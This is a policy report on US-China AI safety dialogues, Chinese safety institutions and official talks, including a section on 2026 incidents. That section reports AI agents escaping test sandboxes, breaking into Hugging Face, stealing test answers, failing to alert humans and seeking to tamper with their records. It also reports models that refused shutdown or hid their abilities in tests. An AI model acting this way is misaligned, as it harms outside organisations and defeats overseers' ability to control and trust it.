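Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group has met five times and published a joint statement each time. The table combines IDAIS's own account of the first four meetings, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, with Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) and opening dates from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

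| Meeting | Signatories included | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 18–20 October 2023 | The four founders, Zeng Yi | Register powerful models; shut down any that cross a red line |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | The founders, Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi | Five specific red lines |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hinton, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi | Emergency plans; evidence of safety before release; ways to verify it |
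| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | The founders, Hinton, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | The founders | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

At the first meeting the signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI. They wanted governments to be able to shut down a dangerous system and all its copies, and AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They hadn't yet decided what the red lines should be.

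Five months later they had. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
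- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Without the rule on deception, a system could cross the other lines while passing every test. The signatories also proposed that countries register large training runs, and that companies lose access to world markets unless their home country's rules meet a common standard. The rule on self-improvement allows AI to improve itself if people approve, so a company whose managers consent could let AI do most of its research and race as fast as it liked without breaking the rule.

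The Venice proposals would do more to slow a race. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) suggests that once a model passes an early-warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve its developer's safety case before any further training. A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm. The statement also calls for research on how one state could check another's claims about safety. The fourth step of the argument for persuading Beijing requires such checks.

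In Shanghai the scientists said that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. In London they focused on misuse, predicting that people with very few resources would be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year. The full London text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), mentions loss of control only briefly, as a later risk. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They also asked for a legal duty to test models with strong hacking abilities and delay their release if necessary.

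Someone can sign such a statement without thinking the danger is close. Zhang Yaqin, one of the founders, put truly autonomous general AI 15 to 20 years away.

### Other regular meetings

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Their teams meet in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The two main results, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, are parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreement on the importance of keeping nuclear decisions under human control. The glossaries let each side see what the other means by ambiguous terms such as *shikong* (loss of control) without agreeing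 on one definition.

Each July, Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, holds forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where a larger Chinese audience can hear the warnings. The speakers in 2024 included Bengio, Zeng Yi and Gao Wen. Gao, who has lectured the Politburo, still rejected a slowdown two years later. The 2026 forum discussed open-weight models and AI that improves itself.

*Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) describes a panel on the dangers of runaway AI that US Senator Bernie Sanders hosted at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video, and the American researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger attended in person. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that a superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid a catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. Xue complained that existing agreements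 on AI were fragmented. Here the Chinese experts were warning Americans, which could help with the third step if it convinced people in Washington that some influential Chinese people shared their fear.

### Who can reach China's leaders

Yao has the most prestige. In June 2024 Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work, and a month later Yao told the World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The letter shows that Xi values Yao, and perhaps makes it safer for Yao to speak bluntly, but it doesn't show that Xi accepts his warnings. Brakel (2024) reads too much into it in *Panda vs. Eagle*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, by listing it among signs that the more cautious voices in Beijing were winning.

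In July 2025 Yao, Hinton and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the Politburo's 24 members. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Hinton probably raised the loss-of-control risks he was discussing in public that week. The official account of the meeting mentions safety only in general terms. IDAIS participants also met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues. The organisers say officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but they are the only source for this claim.

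Other participants have more regular work for the state:

- **Xue Lan** advises the State Council. He also chaired the committee that wrote the Science Ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI.
- **Zeng Yi**, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee for AI governance and directs a safety institute in Beijing. In March 2026 he chaired a meeting on a new report about frontier AI risks for the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led international body, with Xue among the advisers.
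- **Fu Ying** is a former vice foreign minister and led the development of a set of AI principles in 2019.
- **Zhou Bowen** directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the AI safety working group at TC260, the standards committee. He attended the Shanghai dialogue but isn't on its list of signatories.

Zhou probably has the most direct influence on technical rules. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to an AI system's abilities. Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, publicly praised the idea in 2025. Keeping the two in proportion could mean delaying stronger models or just spending more on safety.

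Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, wasn't an IDAIS signatory. He is a former university president who hadn't spoken publicly about frontier safety before the briefing. That July he warned that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". If he gave the Politburo the same warning, it came from someone outside the IDAIS group.

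### China's AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed history of the association. This Carnegie study is based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

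The three researchers trace Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risks back to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The push for a Chinese AI safety institute came after the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Britain invited China to the summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Chinese experts wanted a counterpart so that they could take part in the same conversations. When Tegmark raised the idea at a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

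The solution was a network of existing bodies, so the government didn't have to choose one over the others. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest the founders wanted to emphasise safety abroad and development at home.

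In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association appeared to have no power to make a company submit a model for testing or delay its release.

CnAISDA has official support, as Huo confirmed in July 2025. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to have a voice in international discussions, while the association's leaders seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. Geopolitechs expected a new Chinese-led world AI organisation to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety. The association was still active on 18 July 2026, when it brought more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants together in Shanghai for a closed meeting on testing and standards,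 according to Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026). The report describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in its contacts abroad, but mentions no new powers at home.

### Did official texts borrow from the dialogues?

The clearest borrowing is in the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris. In Beijing in March 2024, the IDAIS scientists wanted governments to be able to "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Paris document calls for the ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and its Chinese version is even closer, using the words for "distribution and operation". The document also repeats the Venice statement's call for scientific consensus on risks and red lines, followed by early-warning thresholds, and adds stock phrases from Chinese diplomacy, such as "extensive consultation, joint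 contribution, and shared benefits". Yao, Xue and Zeng were involved in both the dialogues and the association, so they probably brought the wording with them.

It is harder to show that ideas from these dialogues reached government documents. In September 2024, TC260's first safety framework described a future AI that might copy itself and seek power. The IDAIS scientists had drawn red lines against both in Beijing six months earlier, and CAICT and other Chinese institutions had experts who followed such discussions. Borrowing is plausible, but Western researchers had been writing about both dangers for years, and TC260's scenario also included self-awareness, which wasn't one of the red lines. The framework also described the danger without adopting the scientists' proposed ban on building such systems.

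Several other similarities have earlier Chinese sources. Xi's phrase in July 2026 that AI must be "always under human control" matches the English translation of the 2021 norms from Xue's committee, which predate IDAIS by two years. The first IDAIS statement's demand for rapid shutdown resembles the "stop button" that China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had called for three months earlier. In the same speech, quoted by MIRI, Zhang asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms". Similar language about risk warning and emergency response appeared in the Politburo's study session of April 2025. Singer and colleagues saw that session as a sign that CnAISDA's founders might be influencing the leadership, but the language could just as easily have come from Chinese officials.

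In other cases, only the wording is similar. The first IDAIS statement called AI *safety* a global public good. Premier Li Qiang said in July 2025 that *AI* should be an international public good, which is mainly an argument for sharing the technology with poorer countries. The scientists also asked governments in 2023 to "rein in reckless competition". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang used the words "reckless competition" at Davos in 2025, but he spoke in Chinese, so an interpreter may have chosen "reckless".

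TC260's third framework, from September 2026, cites models that refused to shut down or hid their abilities in tests. The IDAIS scientists had warned about this behaviour in Shanghai a year earlier. But AI companies had published many examples themselves, and both groups could have read them.

CAICT's conduct is evidence that the dialogues did not have a strong influence. CAICT belongs to CnAISDA, and two of its staff, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed the Shanghai statement. Yet its 2025 safety report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to AI Safety in China. The dialogues most likely helped Chinese experts describe catastrophic risks in terms officials could use, without changing how officials ranked those risks.

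Chinese companies borrowed more visibly from a summit between governments than from these unofficial dialogues. In Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a Chinese set of voluntary safety commitments. Five more had joined by the following July. A revised version included a commitment to prevent risks "in frontier fields", without specifying those risks.

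### Objections to the dialogues

One complaint is that the meetings keep bringing together the same people, who are already convinced of the risks. Six of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley also signed the next three statements, and four of those six lead organisations that have hosted the meetings or helped to hold them. This matters because people who helped to found a dialogue don't need to be persuaded by it. Soviet and American scientists made progress in their discussions of missile defence in the 1960s because Millionshchikov, who had called the American proposal crazy, came to take it seriously.

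The group has widened, though, to include Chinese company leaders such as Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Zhu Yibo of StepFun, who have signed statements. Participants who already agree may also leave with better arguments for colleagues at home who don't. Some meetings do reach sceptics such as Gao, who attended Concordia's forum, but attending apparently didn't change Gao's mind about slowing down.

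Critics also say that the engineers who build the most powerful models are often missing from these dialogues. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed two. The engineers' absence makes it harder to discuss what a company could do before it trains its next model. Other meetings partly fill this gap. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a separate international effort on safety research, involved researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as Hu from CAICT.

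A third worry is that the Chinese participants carry official messages. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue but warns that the Party's goals seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies. This worry is difficult to judge. For example, in her article about the launch of CnAISDA, Fu Ying disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. This is a reasonable technical argument, but it also suits China, whose companies lead in releasing such models.

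Yao and Zeng, at least, have said things that appear in no official Chinese text. Zeng signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Participants who repeat the official line can still help Americans understand what Beijing thinks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) adds that the think tank's talks with Tsinghua let experts explore new problems before their governments have settled on a position. It attributes the talks' survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

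The Brookings and Tsinghua experts agreed that human control of nuclear weapons was important, and Xi and Biden endorsed the principle in November 2024. The experts' dialogue may have contributed to that endorsement, but the United States had already adopted the principle as policy in 2022, so American officials didn't need the experts to suggest it.

### Fewer chances for researchers to meet

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, wrote in May 2026 that Track 2 dialogues had "continued quietly" despite the tension between China and the United States. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and the meaning of technical terms among the topics.

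By September Xiao was more worried, writing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly had become "increasingly limited". Xiao wants safe places, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree and compare methods without fearing that they will find it harder to travel or work abroad, or that their employers will face political or regulatory trouble. Xiao thinks the obstacles are more political than technical, since experts already discuss many of the relevant problems.

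Both governments also face what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist safety groups know the most about frontier AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. So even when researchers have a productive meeting, someone has to take their conclusions to officials.

Some contact continues at a higher level. On 25 August 2026, nine days before Xiao's article appeared, Chinese government representatives met scholars and an American group that included the Asia Society for a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the agenda included AI, trade and political trust. Covering the other two topics leaves less time for comparing AI safety tests.

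Xiao's centre organises such dialogues and so has an interest in more of them, but American policy gives the complaint some support. The US government has put BAAI, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its list of restricted foreign organisations, and Singer and colleagues noted in 2025 that proposed US legislation would restrict joint AI research with China.

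## The AI incidents of 2026 and the calls to slow down, as Beijing received them

Between April and August 2026, the public learned that AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot had escaped test environments meant to contain them. That summer, American AI researchers and executives publicly asked for ways to slow the technology down. Chinese officials, journalists and engineers reacted to both, which allows a rough comparison of how they responded to arguments that AI could escape control and to actual escapes.

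### Three escapes

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company kept the model from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations. According to ChinaTalk, Mythos had also broken out of its closed environment during testing, reached the internet and emailed one of Anthropic's researchers.

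Chinese officials seem to have worried more about who owned Mythos than about its escape. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that they feared someone could use it as a weapon against China and asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China have it for ordinary purposes. Chen Yixin, the spy chief, named it as a threat that September.

In May, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggested that Mythos was a major reason AI had returned to the two governments' agenda. It compared the model to Chernobyl, after which governments quickly agreed to report nuclear accidents. Hiroshima may be a closer comparison, because Mythos alarmed Beijing mainly as something powerful that the United States had. That kind of alarm gives a government a reason to talk, but also a reason to want a similar model of its own.

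The July incident was more like an accident. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on a large set of hacking tasks, some of them impossible. Agents got out of the sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the American company that runs the model library. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the agents stole the answers to the test they were taking. According to ChinaTalk, no agent alerted a human, and the evaluator METR found that at least a fifth were interested in tampering with the records of what they had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack.

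OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July. Chatham House notes that a few critics accused it of raising a false alarm, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into other organisations' sites. The Center for American Progress says both companies paused training new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

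In August, according to the Straits Times, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the limits of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) credits a similar finding about K3 to Frontier Security, a US-based group, and is probably describing the same incident. Moonshot had released K3 as an open-weight model in July, so it could no longer recall the model.

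### The appeals to slow down

Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 4 June its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, proposed that the leading AI companies find a way to slow or pause frontier development together. They wanted each company to be able to verify that foreign rivals had stopped, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. They thought the least cautious companies would catch up if one paused alone. The following week Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

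A week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison gives the number of signatories as 1,324, including Amodei, Clark and Pachocki. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune (2026) reports, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't say how these tools should work or when anyone should use them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic added that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, but neither company began a formal pause.

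The executives went further in September. On the 6th, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to try to do what people would consider right.) He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Six days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, quickly agreed.

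On 14 September, however, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, and that "whoever wins AI wins". Anyone in Beijing trying to work out what Americans believed had heard two contradictory answers within three days.

### "Cold War playbook"

Chinese state media attacked Amodei's essay at once. A *Global Times* editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI and keeping American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder, saying that stoking fear, confrontation and vicious competition would harm global AI governance, according to Anadolu's *Çin, yapay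 zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026).

The *Global Times* did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Its editorial warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would itself raise the "risks of loss of control". Four days later, the newspaper's *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) granted that legitimate safety concerns needed global discussion, but objected that the companies asking for a slowdown were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

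Facts support that complaint. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra days before Pachocki's essay, which also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Anthropic, valued at close to $1 trillion, filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days before it proposed a pause in June, and released two new models five days after the proposal. Analysts at Fudan University point out that the figures Anthropic gave as evidence of danger, such as AI writing over 80% of its code, could also persuade investors that the company was ahead.

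Much of this suspicion came from America. The Fudan analysts cite David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who argued that Anthropic wanted rules that would suppress cheaper open models. They also cite Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic and who described its approach as "fear-based marketing" before he joined the calls for a slowdown.

### The two conditions

Beijing had made its distrust public two weeks before Amodei's essay. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The world's press reported on it the next day, because the account often signals official thinking and the post set two conditions for the AI talks the two governments were planning.

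The first condition was that the participants jointly distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The author complained that Washington had started to call Chinese models a safety threat because they were cheap and open, and argued that if an American company could define what was safe, its competitors would always be called "unsafe". ChinaTalk reads this as a sign that Beijing intends to write its own definition of AI safety.

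The second condition was that the United States prove its rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. The author wanted Washington to investigate firms like Anthropic, have outsiders audit them, and publish how their "identification mechanisms" work. The post also accused Anthropic's model, Claude, of covertly monitoring its users.

The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Meanwhile, the federal government has held back American models while leaving Chinese open-weight ones alone. This assessment seems generous, because the audits are more than a year away and the administration keeps its framework for reviewing models secret, so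 Beijing can take little comfort from it.

The first condition is more promising. If both governments named a few dangers unrelated to market share, China could accept limits on those without conceding anything about chips. The Center also mentions a Chinese proposal to jointly test, and possibly regulate, abilities that could cause serious harm. But a government that wanted to avoid limits could argue for years about which abilities meet that definition.

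### Why Anthropic's warnings met such distrust

Anthropic had spent the spring asking Washington to hold China back. In May it published *2028* (2026), a paper describing two versions of the near future. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, and gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the United States fails to act and China catches up.

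Anthropic's first reason is political. It fears that the Communist Party could use advanced AI to strengthen its army and to automate repression, which until now has needed large numbers of human enforcers. The second reason is safety. When two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

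Anthropic can ask for both chip controls and a slowdown without contradicting itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader cuts back on safety when it sees a rival close behind. If chip controls gave American companies a long lead, those companies could stop and test without being overtaken.

To Beijing, the same plan looks like a request to stay in second place. Anthropic says that talks with China about safety go best when the United States is far ahead. Tong Zhao attributes much the same idea about nuclear weapons to Xi, who wants a stronger arsenal to steady relations with Washington, but the two countries can't both be ahead. Amodei's September essay paired the call to slow down with a request that Washington not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and that it stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, as Stan (2026) reports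 in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), reporters at Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, argued that Anthropic published the May paper because it charges far more than DeepSeek and wanted the government to weaken a cheaper competitor. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied the sharing of nuclear safety technology, doubts in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer. He also thinks tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety, particularly if governments one day need to use the chips themselves to check on each other. He allows that the controls might still be worth it, but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

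Restrictions on access to American models caused further resentment. In 2025 Anthropic blocked companies under Chinese control from using its services, citing US national security. In 2026 Washington applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company suspended both for several weeks. Americans could call this restraint, since it cost an American company money, but a Chinese official could equally conclude that Washington keeps the models it thinks are dangerous and shuts China out.

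Anthropic has made a sacrifice for its principles, though not one that would reassure Beijing. Early in 2026 it refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The US government then labelled the company a security risk, which Anthropic said could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. The refusal is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about profit would probably have given in. The Fudan analysts nevertheless treat the dispute as part of Anthropic's brand. The dispute also did not show China whether Anthropic would give up an advantage over Chinese rivals.

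*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) argues that Chinese observers underestimate how sincerely some Americans believe what they say. Political analysts in Beijing look at balance sheets and polls, and look for a coordinated plot against China. At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. Amodei thinks democracy is better than dictatorship and that AI will bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to get it first. The man was baffled that this was the whole explanation.

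Understanding Amodei better might not help, since, taken at his word, he does want China to lose. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post on 13 September that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post spread widely and got sympathetic coverage, some of it in state-owned media. Liu was unhappy about the race, which he expected to make his skills worthless within a year. But he reasoned that if he slowed down, other companies would carry on, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Bessent gave a similar reason for not pausing, which was that China would carry on.

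### What Chinese companies said and did

Chinese technologists were more willing to take the incidents seriously than to accept the Americans' conclusions. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, was struck by the OpenAI agents' persistence. A human hacker gets tired after hundreds of failures, he wrote in July, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and needs to succeed only once. He wanted firm limits on how long agents run and what they can access, with an automatic cut-off when something goes wrong. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", Thorbecke reports.

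None of them proposed slowing down. Zhou thought the main lesson for China was that banks, hospitals and security firms need models they can run and control themselves. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, wanted defenders to "use AI to fight AI" and to treat every agent as a possible traitor inside the organisation. Huawei's Xu even thought Chinese developers might need to speed up.

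To limit misuse, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model was still much better at hacking. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, which lets users try to train the missing skills back in.

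Moonshot gave misuse as its reason for the change, but it had others. The Trump administration had reportedly considered action against Chinese open-weight models, and foreign customers might well avoid a model with a reputation for hacking. K3's escape two months earlier may also have contributed, since a model that is worse at hacking should find it harder to get out of a test. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered, or whether any Chinese official asked for the change.

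### Did events persuade better than arguments?

The best comparison comes from the ministry newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, which covered both Anthropic's paper and the Hugging Face intrusion. In June it dismissed the paper as lobbying. On 26 August OpenAI published its report on the intrusion, and the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. Both reports came with Chinese translations, and the newspaper relied heavily on them when it covered the intrusion on 29 August. Its article used strong but technical language and asked how people could detect such behaviour in time and stop agents from working together.

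This isn't a clean test, because the intrusion embarrassed an American company and the reports contained no demands on China, whereas Anthropic used its paper to ask Washington to act against Chinese companies. The employees' letter might have been a fairer test of the argument alone, since its main request didn't mention chips, but Amodei had signed it.

Another advantage of incidents is that sceptics in Beijing can check them, which they can't do with Amodei's motives. CAICT, for example, has reproduced some of the behaviour itself, so it no longer has to rely on what American companies say.

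The dates also partly support the view that the incidents influenced Beijing. TC260's third safety framework, which describes models escaping from tests, appeared two days after Amodei's essay, much too soon for the essay to have shaped it. But Xi spoke about preventing loss of control on 17 July, four days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. Mythos or the spread of the OpenClaw agent in China that spring may have influenced him, but so may the Chinese experts who had been making the same argument for years.

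American companies also responded more to events. Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June but carried on. It stopped some training in July, after its own models broke into other people's systems.

Chinese state media covered the incident in a way that could lead someone who saw only the headlines to conclude that American AI is dangerous and that Chinese AI protects against it. On the social network Weibo, official accounts promoted the news that OpenAI had lost control of its model and that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese one for help. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day". But Hugging Face seems to have used it mostly afterwards, to work out what had happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who went through both reports, found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack.

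The incidents therefore did more than the appeals to change what Chinese institutions studied and guarded against, but there is no public sign that they made Beijing want a slower race. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expects China to take meaningful action only when it sees AI safety as a domestic priority, as happened with climate policy a decade ago. K3's escape, the closest thing to a domestic incident, took place in a foreign test.

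A serious accident inside China would be a much stronger test, but the world might not hear of it. Swedish instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident, but a model that escaped inside a Chinese company's own network might leave no trace that outsiders could see. Outsiders don't know whether a Chinese developer has already had an incident like OpenAI's.

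## Official talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. If it works, the US government might hear about an AI escape inside a Chinese company that no outsider could have detected. The channel is the most practical result of the official AI talks the two governments began in 2024. Most of the other results are remarks, some of which contradict each other.

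The table separates the outcomes that at least one government published from what leaders and ministers only said.

| Meeting | Who took part | Published outcome | Only said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US security and technology officials; Chinese diplomats | Separate summaries, no agreement | |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
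| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | |
| New York, around 20 September 2026 | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | China confirmed a first exchange on AI | US proposal for incident alerts |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Trump wants AI left "exactly where it is" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Xi's call for human control of AI, in China's summary | "Joint guardrails"; humans in military decisions |

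### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met for one day in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team with a good deal of technical knowledge. Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials from the science, industry, planning and cyberspace agencies.

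The Americans wanted to compare how each government managed the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese side protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each government then issued its own summary, and neither announced a date for another meeting. No second round took place before Biden left office.

The Chinese protest largely matched the objection sceptics had predicted around 2023. A technical expert cannot answer it by explaining how to test a model.

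In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their summaries of the meeting. They also called for prudence in developing military AI.

The United States, Britain and France had adopted the principle that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons by 2022, and urged China and Russia to follow. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document that included the principle, but China declined. It isn't clear why Xi accepted it two months later. He probably gave up little by doing so, since there was no sign that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles.

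The Lima statement covers the decision to fire, but not the sensors and software that inform it. If China launched on warning and an AI system produced the warning, a person would still decide, but within minutes and with little other information. Neither country can check what software the other runs in its command bunkers. Still, the statement contains the only specific limit on the use of AI that both governments have clearly put in writing.

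### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

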